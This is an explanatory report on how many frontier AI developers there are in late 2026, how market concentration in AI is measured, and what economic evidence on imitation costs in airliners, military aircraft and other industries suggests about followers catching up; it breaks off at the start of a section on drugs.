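# How many frontier AI developers will there be as imitation gets cheaper?

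## What is a frontier AI developer, and how many are there now?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model matches, or nearly matches, the most capable model in existence at the time. These models are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, work through a physics problem or draft a contract. In late 2026 three companies clearly fit this definition: Anthropic and OpenAI, both of San Francisco, and Google, which builds its models in its Google DeepMind division. Other companies, many of them Chinese, reach similar ability some months later and at much lower cost. A follower is a developer that reaches a given level of ability after a frontier developer has shown it, and the lag is the time between the two.

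The answer "three" depends heavily on how strictly one reads the word "nearly". A somewhat looser reading gives about six developers and a very loose one about twenty, so two people can disagree about whether AI is a concentrated industry simply because they are counting different things.

### Making a model and running it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. To train it, a developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. Further rounds of training sharpen particular skills, such as reasoning in steps or carrying out a long task on a computer. The resulting weights are stored in a file, which the developer runs on specialised chips to compute answers, each taking seconds or minutes.

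Training is mostly a fixed cost, which a firm must pay before its first sale and which stays the same however many people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which pays for data, specialised staff and computing power. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more answer. Customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that its Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a review by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. These prices include whatever the seller can charge above marginal cost, and that surplus has to pay for training.

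The two costs have become a little harder to separate, because a model can now do better by computing for longer before it answers. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its own index. The model scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost $10.04. Customers therefore buy part of a model's apparent ability each time they use it, and a follower that wants to match a leader's best score may also need to match the leader's running costs.

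Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on servers they control and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. The fixed cost of having a model at that level then falls to roughly the price of a download for everyone else, but they still pay the marginal cost of running it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to release its weights, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip, so anyone running the model would need to own or rent a good deal of hardware.

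### Who has been first?

AI ability has no natural unit, so a ranking of developers has to start from tests of their models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The strictest way to count frontier developers is to include only those that have recently held or shared first place on such an index.

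On the first index, that list has three names, and their order keeps changing. In January 2026 OpenAI led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google's next model led by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By June Anthropic was first and OpenAI second, according to a copy of the scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic still led on 27 October, with 58, but a day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release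 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the year, so the order can be compared across dates but the scores can't.

Epoch AI's index supports a slightly shorter list. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put OpenAI first. In October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the top score, and Google was only "the closest it's been to the frontier since February" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models topped the index. A strict reader using only Epoch's index might therefore count just two frontier developers. A third set of tests, built around fields such as chip design, finance and biology, also put OpenAI first (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026,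 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Who leads in a given week seems to matter little, because the definition of a frontier developer requires only a near match, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another".

A count of frontier developers is steadier over a window of about a year than over a month. At the start of September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, Google had not released the flagship its chief executive had promised for June, and a Meta model had just passed everything Google offered, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). A count that week would have found two frontier developers. On 30 September a new Google model drew level with OpenAI's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and four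 weeks later Google was first. Google can hardly have acquired the underlying ability in those eight weeks, so the ranking had been tracking its release schedule.

A harder problem with "the most capable model in existence" is that outsiders may never have tested it. Google at first gave both of its new flagships only to selected users. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes how in April 2026 Anthropic released one model to the public and offered another, Claude Mythos Preview, only to chosen partners. Public indexes rank only the models that testers can reach, so they would not show whether one of the three leaders had pulled well ahead internally.

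### Who is within six months?

One simple way to count the developers close behind the leaders is to include each company whose best model now scores at least as high as the best model anywhere did about six months earlier. The June list allows a rough version of this count. OpenAI had the leading score in January, at 50, and by June five followers had passed it: Alibaba (56.6), MiniMax (54.7), Xiaomi (53.8), xAI (53.2) and DeepSeek (51.5). The scale had held steady, since Google's February model still scored 57 in June. Adding the three leaders gives at least eight developers within roughly five months of the lead.

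Evidence from the autumn suggests the followers are further behind. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it rests on private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on. The leader's margin over the best open-weight model was 3 points on the old tests and 12 on the new ones. The best released models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, scored 32, below the 36 of Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. The leading model in February, from Google, had scored 30 on the previous version of the index. Scores from the two versions are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that in October DeepSeek and Z.ai were near the level of February's leading model, which would put them outside a six-month limit.

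Three followers, Meta, Moonshot and xAI, have a better claim to be frontier developers. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which tests professional tasks, scores Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856, against 1,866 for Opus 5.5. The margin of error is about 26 points, so these three models are tied. On another office-work test, the Meta and Moonshot models and xAI's Grok 4.7 all beat the Google model that ranked first overall in October. Moonshot's case is weaker outside office work and coding. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the full October index, and 34 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks where the leader scored 63. Mantell and Stewart also report that the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The autumn evidence for xAI is thin because it comes from a single test. About six developers is a fair count for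 this group, but a different choice of tests could make it eight or ten.

### Who releases notable models at all?

The loosest count includes every organisation whose models people in the field think worth comparing. Artificial Analysis' chart for Fable 5.2 covers sixteen developers. It includes all those already named except MiniMax, plus Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection from the United States, Mistral from France, and Tencent and InclusionAI from China. (It lists xAI as SpaceXAI.) Amazon also trains its own models but is missing from the chart. Bengio and colleagues' examples of general-purpose language systems add Cohere of Canada and LG of South Korea. That makes about twenty developers in all, and a longer search would find more.

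| Definition | Number in late 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Held or shared first place on a broad index during the year | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Within about six months of the lead | About 6 | The three above, with Meta, Moonshot and xAI. Borderline: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi |
| Releases notable models | About 20 | All of the above, with Amazon, Mistral, Nvidia, Tencent, InclusionAI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, Cohere and LG |

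### Measuring concentration

A headcount gives a company with half the market the same weight as a company with a hundredth of it. Economists correct for this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), or concentration index. It takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Three equal firms score about 3,333. If the three hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent instead, the index rises to 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is 3 for the equal firms and about 2.2 for the unequal ones. Competition authorities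 in the United States treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used this index to compare every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. He reports a score of about 490 in 2025 for the organisations that produce frontier models, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. When he groups the same kind of data by country, the score is about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The two results are compatible, as a simple example with scores close to the real ones shows. If there were twenty developers of equal size, ten in the United States and ten in China, each developer would have 5 per cent and the index by developer would be 20 × 25 = 500. Each country would have 50 per cent, so the index by country would be 2 × 2,500 = 5,000.

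The two figures come from different years, though, and the later one is less reliable because it covers only 23 models, released up to July 2026. A split of sixteen, six and one among three countries would produce 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower that by about 600 points. Akimitsu's counts for 2025 allow a fairer comparison. Of 164 models that year, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, which puts the country index between about 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 are divided among countries. That is still more than eight times the developer index for the same year. Most of the twenty or so developers answer to one of two governments, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to regulate the industry.

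The score of 490 is based on each company's share of models released, so a company that releases ten middling models has ten times the share of a company that releases only the world's best model. Google's four releases in seven weeks this autumn would give it four times the share that one release would, however capable the models were. The dataset also has 164 entries in a year, so its definition of "frontier" is much broader than nearly matching the best model. A developer index of 490 is therefore consistent with a frontier of three companies.

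Usage is closer to what people ordinarily mean by market share. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 1,149 for 20 July 2026 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. That is about as concentrated as a market of nine equal firms. The largest provider had 19 per cent and no other reached 16. He warns that this is a snapshot of one platform. It probably makes the market look more fragmented than it is, because a routing service attracts customers who like to switch between models, and because its traffic doesn't include purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models made up about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter.

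Revenue would be a better measure of who can afford to train the next model, but Akimitsu gives no concentration index for it. Besanson's account of business customers in April 2026 suggests a much more concentrated market than OpenRouter's, with three major providers, again Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If those three took all the revenue from business customers, the index would be at least 3,333, its value when three firms have equal shares.

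### Why copying could push the number either way

Followers can now learn a great deal from a model that somebody else paid to develop, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As this gets cheaper, more companies can afford to offer a given level of ability, so the second and third rows of the table should grow longer. But the leader has to recover its fixed cost, and it earns the most during its lead time, when it can sell something no follower offers.

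Cheaper copying lets more firms enter the market, but it also reduces the reward for developing a leading model. In a hypothetical case, a model costs $600 million to develop and earns $100 million a month above its running costs until a good copy appears and competition eliminates that surplus. The developer makes $200 million if the copy takes eight months to appear but loses $200 million if it takes four. A company that expects a four-month lead would do better to train a smaller model or wait and copy a rival's. Economists already dispute whether the fixed cost of a leading model leaves room for more than a very few firms, and a shorter lead makes that cost harder to recover.

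## How much does copying cost in other industries, and does cheap copying bring more competitors?

Waiting to copy a rival's product pays only if the copy costs much less than the original. Economists measure the saving with the imitation cost ratio, which is the cost of copying an innovation divided by the cost of creating it. Most of the evidence on this ratio outside AI comes from two American studies of the 1980s. One team collected costs for particular products, and another surveyed research managers in more than a hundred manufacturing industries. Economists have found it hard to improve on these studies. Evans (2013), in *An Introduction to Levin, Klevorick, Nelson, and Winter (1987)*, still judged that the economics of innovation "has not advanced much".

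### What 48 copies cost

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) covers 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield later explained in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they chose the firms more or less at random from the major ones in the north-eastern United States, then chose products those firms had recently introduced. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, so the figures for those reflect actual experience. The figures for the other 14, which nobody had yet copied, rely on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

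They counted all the costs of legally developing a copy and bringing it to market, including applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, factory equipment, and the start-up costs of manufacturing and marketing. If the original had a patent, they also included the cost of "inventing around" it, which means designing a product that does the same job without infringing. A comparable figure for an AI model would include the hardware, the earlier experiments and the work of finding customers, as well as the final training run.

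On this definition, a copy cost on average about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long. But costs varied widely. About half the products had a cost ratio below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about one in seven the copy cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield traces many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had built up by developing and making related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals can't easily acquire it for some time.

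The 70 per cent figure compares the time taken to develop a copy with the time taken to develop the original, and does not measure how long after the original the copy goes on sale. Mansfield's team measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day the copy went on sale. Suppose an innovator takes ten months to develop a product and an imitator takes seven. If the imitator starts on the day the original goes on sale, it is seven months behind. If it hears rumours and starts four months earlier, it is only three months behind. Copying can therefore take nearly as long as inventing and still leave the innovator with only a short lead, provided that rivals start work before the original goes on sale.

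Patents gave only limited protection against copying. Within four years of launch, rivals had copied about 60 per cent of the patented products that succeeded commercially. The sample included at most 33 patented products, so sampling error could move that share by about 17 percentage points in either direction, but even the low end would mean that many patents did not give a monopoly for their full life. The firms' median estimate was that a patent had raised the cost of copying by 11 per cent. For six of the 33 products in a breakdown in Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, however, the firms estimated that a patent at least doubled that cost.

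Firms kept introducing new products even though rivals could copy them at about two-thirds of the cost. Mansfield attributes this partly to other obstacles imitators faced, such as lacking a well-known brand, but mostly to the innovators' belief that they would still profit if imitators appeared within a few years. This is some reason to think cheap copying won't put an end to expensive AI models, but a limited one, because AI imitators arrive within months.

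### What research managers reported

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked managers about typical innovations instead of tracing particular ones. They received 650 replies, about 42 per cent of those they sought, from managers in 130 lines of business such as plastics, semiconductors and aircraft. Each manager estimated what it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The researchers found the median reply in each line of business and then tabulated those medians. The middle line of business gave these answers for new products:

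| Type of new product | Cost of duplicating it, as a share of the innovator's R&D cost | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 6 months to 1 year |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years |
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years |

These percentages are based on research and development (R&D) costs alone, whereas Mansfield's also included factories and marketing, but the two sets of results still agree fairly well. The survey also shows that important innovations cost more to copy than routine ones. In 42 of 127 lines of business, the median manager thought that duplicating a major patented product would cost more than the original R&D or be impossible in time.

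The effect of patents varied widely by industry. By the managers' estimates, a patent raised the cost of copying a new drug by 40 percentage points, a new chemical product by 25 to 30 points, and a new electronics product by only 7 to 15 points. Mansfield's firms had also reported the largest effect for drugs, at about 30 per cent, compared with roughly 10 per cent for chemicals and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. Levin and colleagues think patents work best in chemistry because it is much easier to show that two molecules are identical than to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same work in substantially the same way.

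Complexity can also protect a product without legal protection. Managers in guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery reported that patents did little for them, yet they rated the cost of duplication as very high, presumably because such products are hard to take apart and understand. In most industries, managers ranked patents well below other defences. On a scale where 7 means "very effective", they gave patents on new products an average of 4.3 for preventing copying, compared with 5.4 for lead time and 5.6 for superior sales and service.

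### Why imitators need their own researchers

The survey also covered how firms learn what a rival has done. The managers rated seven methods on the same scale:

| Way of learning about a rival's technology | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent R&D | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Reverse engineering (taking the product apart) | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
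| Hiring the innovator's R&D staff | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Independent research ranks first, which seems odd because copying is meant to avoid repeating the research. Its lead over reverse engineering is small for products, and managers may have scored it highly simply because a firm that solves a problem itself no longer needs to know how its rival solved it. Economists also have a better explanation, which they call absorptive capacity.

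*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. It argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, a chemist who has spent years on similar compounds can read a rival's patent and see which steps are difficult and which details are missing, while a newcomer can tell only that the recipe doesn't work. A firm's own research therefore produces both its own inventions and the skill to use other people's. Mansfield similarly describes R&D as a window on the outside world that lets a firm respond quickly to its rivals.

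The imitation cost ratio leaves most of this out. The rivals that chose to copy the 34 products in Mansfield's study were presumably those that could do so relatively cheaply. The 65 per cent figure is roughly the ratio for a firm that already had suitable staff and equipment. An outsider would have to pay for those first, so its ratio would be higher and might well exceed 100 per cent.

In 100 of 129 lines of business, the median manager thought that five or fewer firms could duplicate a major new product, and the most common answer was three to five. For a typical new product, it was six to ten. These may be underestimates, because Levin and colleagues surveyed only companies with publicly traded securities and so probably missed many start-ups. Even so, a product can be fairly cheap to copy for the few firms able to copy it. Having about six AI developers within six months of the lead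 would not be unusual by the standards of this survey.

Absorptive capacity also complicates the claim that copying discourages research. If a firm must do research to learn from others, it has more reason to do research when there is more to learn. Cohen and Levinthal tested this by comparing research spending as a share of sales across industries. AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity* summarises the result as a positive relationship between that share and spillovers, the knowledge that leaks from one firm to others. Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* credits Cohen and Levinthal with showing that spillovers can make one firm's research more worthwhile when other firms do more research.

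The effect of imitation on a firm's research also depends on whether its rivals innovate. Ceccagnoli, in *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, used a 1994 survey of American industrial research to separate competitors that innovate from those that don't. Imitation by innovating rivals discouraged a firm's own research, but less so where more of its rivals did not innovate. This would make sense if firms that do no research of their own are poor imitators.

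### Does cheap copying bring more competitors?

Cheap copying probably does bring more competitors for individual products. Mansfield's team used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate the imitation cost ratio to whether each successful product had attracted an imitator within four years. Imitation was more likely when the ratio was low. The result could easily have been the opposite, because an innovator that expects cheap copies can cut its price in advance to make copying less attractive.

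Mansfield reports that industries tend to be less concentrated when firms can copy one another's products and processes easily and cheaply, a relationship he calls "surprisingly close". He later added that the findings rested on limited data. Forty-eight products from four broad industries allow few comparisons between industries, so the close fit could be luck.

Factory costs may also explain part of the relationship between copying costs and concentration. Suppose an innovator spends $50 million on research and $50 million on a factory, and a copier avoids four-fifths of the research but needs the same factory. The copy costs $60 million against the innovator's $100 million, a ratio of 0.60. If the factory costs $450 million instead, the copy costs $460 million against $500 million, and the ratio rises to 0.92, even though knowledge leaks equally well in both cases. An industry with $450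 million factories will usually have fewer firms because fewer can afford to enter, so high ratios and high concentration would appear together even if leaks had no effect on the number of firms. Mansfield found that the share of the innovator's costs going to research helped explain differences in the ratio. In AI, computing hardware is the nearest equivalent of the factory, and a follower that learned a leader's methods for free could still have to spend a lot on hardware.

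Causation may also run from concentration to copying costs. Levin and colleagues describe how established semiconductor firms licensed patents widely to one another but rarely to a newcomer until it had won a significant position in the market, which made copying harder for outsiders. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* argues more generally that market structure and innovation are determined simultaneously, and that large sunk costs (money a firm can't recover if it leaves) limit how many firms can enter and survive.

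The survey of managers covers 130 lines of business instead of four industries, but managers in the same line of business disagreed so much about the cost of duplication that differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Differences in the time required were clearer. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches doubted that managers all used the scale in the same way, since one manager's five might be another's four or six. Richard Gilbert, another commentator, noted that firms driven out by competition could not appear in the sample. If nobody can reliably measure the typical cost of copying in an industry, it is hard to show that this cost explains the industry's concentration.

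Levin and Reiss (1989), in *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers*, attempted a more careful test with the same survey. In their model firms enter a market until profits fall to zero. At that point each firm's margin between price and marginal cost just covers its research and its other fixed costs. Margins also shrink as the number of firms grows, and combining the two conditions gives:

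H = ε × (R + F)

Here H is the concentration index on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. R is research spending as a share of sales, and F is other fixed costs as a share of sales. If ε is 2 and R and F add up to 10 per cent of sales, H is 0.2, or 2,000 on the usual scale, which corresponds to five equal firms. If they add up to 20 per cent, H is 0.4 and there is room for only two or three firms.

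Copying affects this result through R, and it can raise or lower the number of firms. When more of each firm's knowledge reaches its rivals, each has less reason to pay for research, so R falls and the market can support more firms. But leaked knowledge can also become more useful to a firm that combines it with its own research. In that case firms spend more on research, so R rises and the market can support fewer firms. To predict how cheaper copying will change the number of firms, one has to know whether the copy replaces the follower's own research or makes that research more valuable.

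The data were too weak to settle which effect is larger. Levin and Reiss used 116 lines of business, but their estimates of how far knowledge spread were too imprecise to rule out no spread at all. Their equation for concentration also failed a statistical test. The most suggestive result was for electronics. Assuming every firm benefited fully from its rivals' research, doubling the industry's pool of research on production methods cut a firm's costs by about 5 per cent, roughly twice the average for all industries. Electronics firms still spent heavily on research, as one would expect if useful leaks encourage it. Levin and Reiss concluded that a better model would treat the ease of copying as depending partly on what firms choose to keep secret.

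Later work gives some support to the link between cheaper copying and more competitors, mainly in young industries. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2023) models ideas passing between firms when the firms meet, and fits the model to the growing number of firms in the early car and personal computer industries. The fit shows that the spread of ideas could account for the growth, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as rising demand.

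Innovation itself doesn't always favour the largest firms. Mansfield also asked 24 firms about more than 65 major innovations in chemicals, petroleum, steel and drugs. Fewer than half of the new products increased the market share of the four largest firms, and many came from companies that were outside the market or not among its leaders. New production processes were less helpful to small firms. Most of those in chemicals and petroleum, and about half of those in steel, raised the minimum size at which a plant could operate efficiently.

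All of this evidence concerns the total number of competitors, including those that never catch the market leader. In *Laggards imitate, leaders innovate*, Liao found that imitation raised a firm's productivity less the closer the firm was to the best in its field. Liao's explanation is that a firm near the top has fewer better firms to learn from and has to search harder for something worth copying. If AI follows the same pattern, cheaper copying should increase the number of developers close behind the frontier more than the number at it.

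## Why did latecomers catch up in some industries and not in others?

Latecomers have caught up in airliners, drugs and computer chips, but at very different costs. Airbus needed about thirty years and a great deal of government money to catch up with Boeing. A firm can copy a simple pill for a few million dollars, but copying an antibody drug can cost a hundred million or more. The number of firms making the most advanced chips has fallen from nearly twenty to three in about twenty years, even though knowledge has leaked between firms for most of the industry's history.

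### Airliners and the problem of fitting the parts together

In the early 1970s three American companies, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, made large jet airliners. Lockheed's TriStar and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service within a year of each other, did much the same job and split a market that was probably big enough for only one of them. Lockheed built 250 TriStars, lost about $2.5 billion and stopped making airliners in 1984. McDonnell Douglas kept making updated versions of its old designs until Boeing bought it in 1997.

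Experience gives an established maker a large cost advantage. The engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time total output doubled. At that rate, an established company needs about a sixth as much labour to build its 1,024th aircraft of a type as a newcomer needs to build its fourth. The newcomer has to match the established maker's prices, so it loses money on its early sales even if its design is just as good.

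Governments paid for those losses at Airbus, which France and West Germany founded in 1970. The governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing each aircraft and took repayment as a charge on each sale, so taxpayers bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. The first model, the A300, entered service in 1974 and sold so slowly that in 1977 Airbus lent four to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines, almost free, for six months. Eastern then bought 23. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003.

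Airbus also began with partner companies that had already built jet airliners, including the supersonic Concorde. It could buy the A300's engines from General Electric in the United States. Government money gave experienced firms time to learn the rest, but it would probably have done less for beginners.

Bombardier, a Canadian maker of smaller jets, had experience but ran short of time and money. In 2008 it launched the C Series to compete with the smallest Boeing and Airbus models. Airlines liked the aircraft, but it entered service in 2016, more than two years late, and its development cost rose from about $3.4 billion to about $6 billion. The government of Quebec put in $1 billion. In 2017, after a complaint from Boeing, the US Commerce Department proposed import duties of nearly 300 per cent. A US trade tribunal rejected the duties in January 2018, but by then Bombardier had agreed to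 give Airbus a majority stake for no cash. Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220, so the successful design did not add a competitor to the market.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan had built wings for Boeing for years when it launched a regional jet, later named the SpaceJet, in 2008. It planned to deliver the first one in 2013, but the aircraft didn't fly until 2015. Mitsubishi then had to redesign much of its wiring and the layout of its electronics to satisfy safety regulators. It cancelled the project in 2023 after spending about 1 trillion yen, or more than $7 billion, without delivering any aircraft. Mitsubishi had not learned from making parts to Boeing's designs how to get a whole aircraft to work together, or how to prove to regulators that it was safe.

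China's state-owned COMAC has more patient backing. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2020 that it had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support. COMAC was founded in 2008 to build the C919, a rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, and delivered the first one in December 2022. By the end of September 2026 it had delivered 43, including 11 that year, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). Airbus delivers several hundred A320-family aircraft a year. The C919 works as an airliner, since the same Chinese state newspaper reports that each one averages 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for an A320.

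COMAC still can't make a C919 without foreign suppliers. The engines come from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran, and a Chinese replacement is still in development. COMAC's deliveries fell by 35 per cent in 2026 as trade tensions restricted its access to Western engines and avionics (electronics), according to *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* by CAPA, an aviation research firm. CAPA says Chinese replacements would give COMAC more control over its supplies but might make foreign airlines less willing to buy.

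Even Chinese airlines still buy from the leaders. China Eastern, which flies the most C919s, has just ordered CFM engines for 101 new Airbus jets (Comoglio, 2026, *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets*). Regulators also matter, and in June the C919 was still waiting for European approval (NBR, 2026, *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval*). After 18 years COMAC is a real follower with a large home market, but large airliners still have only two leading makers.

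### Why stolen designs did not produce an equal fighter

COMAC had to buy what it could not make. Military aircraft are a stronger test of copying, because China also stole many of the designs. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with Germany's attempt to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier battleships obsolete in 1906.

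Germany had built advanced warships for little more than a decade and had at first ignored intelligence about the new British design, but it still caught up in three to five years. German steelmakers and chemical firms could apply what they already knew to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate, 2.45 per cent for the British and 2.3 per cent for the Germans.

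China was less successful at copying stealth fighters, even though it had more help. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including blueprints of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, recruited former employees of Western aerospace companies, and bought Russian engines to study. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior in stealth and engines, and probably in electronics. China spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but some of its J-20s still used Russian engines in 2018.

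Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every added part can interfere with others. The number of pairs that might conflict rises from about 45,000 with 300 parts to 45 billion with 300,000. Most of these pairs never conflict, but engineers have to find and fix the ones that do. Software adds further complexity. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code and the F-22 on 1.7 million.

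On this account, complexity hinders copiers in two ways. It raises the absorptive capacity a country needs, because skills from making cars or civilian ships no longer carry over to weapons. The Soviet Union learned through a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. Complexity also leaves more of the knowledge unwritten, because engineers find out by testing which small details matter and may never record the reasons. In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States repeatedly failed to remake a material for its nuclear warheads because it had kept few records and most of the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million.

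This kind of knowledge is also spread across too many people for an imitator to acquire it by hiring. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a defector from the F-35 program could supply only a small part of what a rival would need.

The evidence on cost is weaker than the evidence on time. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, and conclude that China saved only 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. More importantly, the price of one more aircraft is a poor measure of how much China saved on design, which is where stolen blueprints should help most. The assessment of the J-20's electronics is also indirect, because little was public about its radar and sensor software. Gilli and Gilli inferred the software's quality from reported problems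 with the flight controls.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh criticized Gilli and Gilli's argument in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), an exchange of letters with them. Horowitz, a political scientist, had argued in earlier work that copying a specific technology isn't especially hard, and that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology easier to steal. In his theory, the greater obstacles are the money a new weapon requires and the changes an armed force must make to use it well. A recent US Air Force analysis fits that view, though the air force is not a neutral judge. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), the analysis argues that China has concentrated on stealth technology and overlooked how American forces combine it with everything else.

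Robert Farley, another critic, pointed out that China was second only to the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place in stealth may be worth little, because a few loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. That is a fair point about air combat, but it applies much less to most commercial products, because a customer may buy something slightly worse if it costs half as much.

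Events since 2019 also give the critics some support. China now builds the J-20 in large numbers and is moving to its own engines, according to a commentary in National Security Journal. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* argues that two new Chinese combat aircraft designs should end the idea that China only copies. But James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, says espionage made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). Stolen designs probably helped China become a strong follower sooner without sparing it the long work of becoming an equal.

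### Drugs that reveal their recipe and drugs that don't

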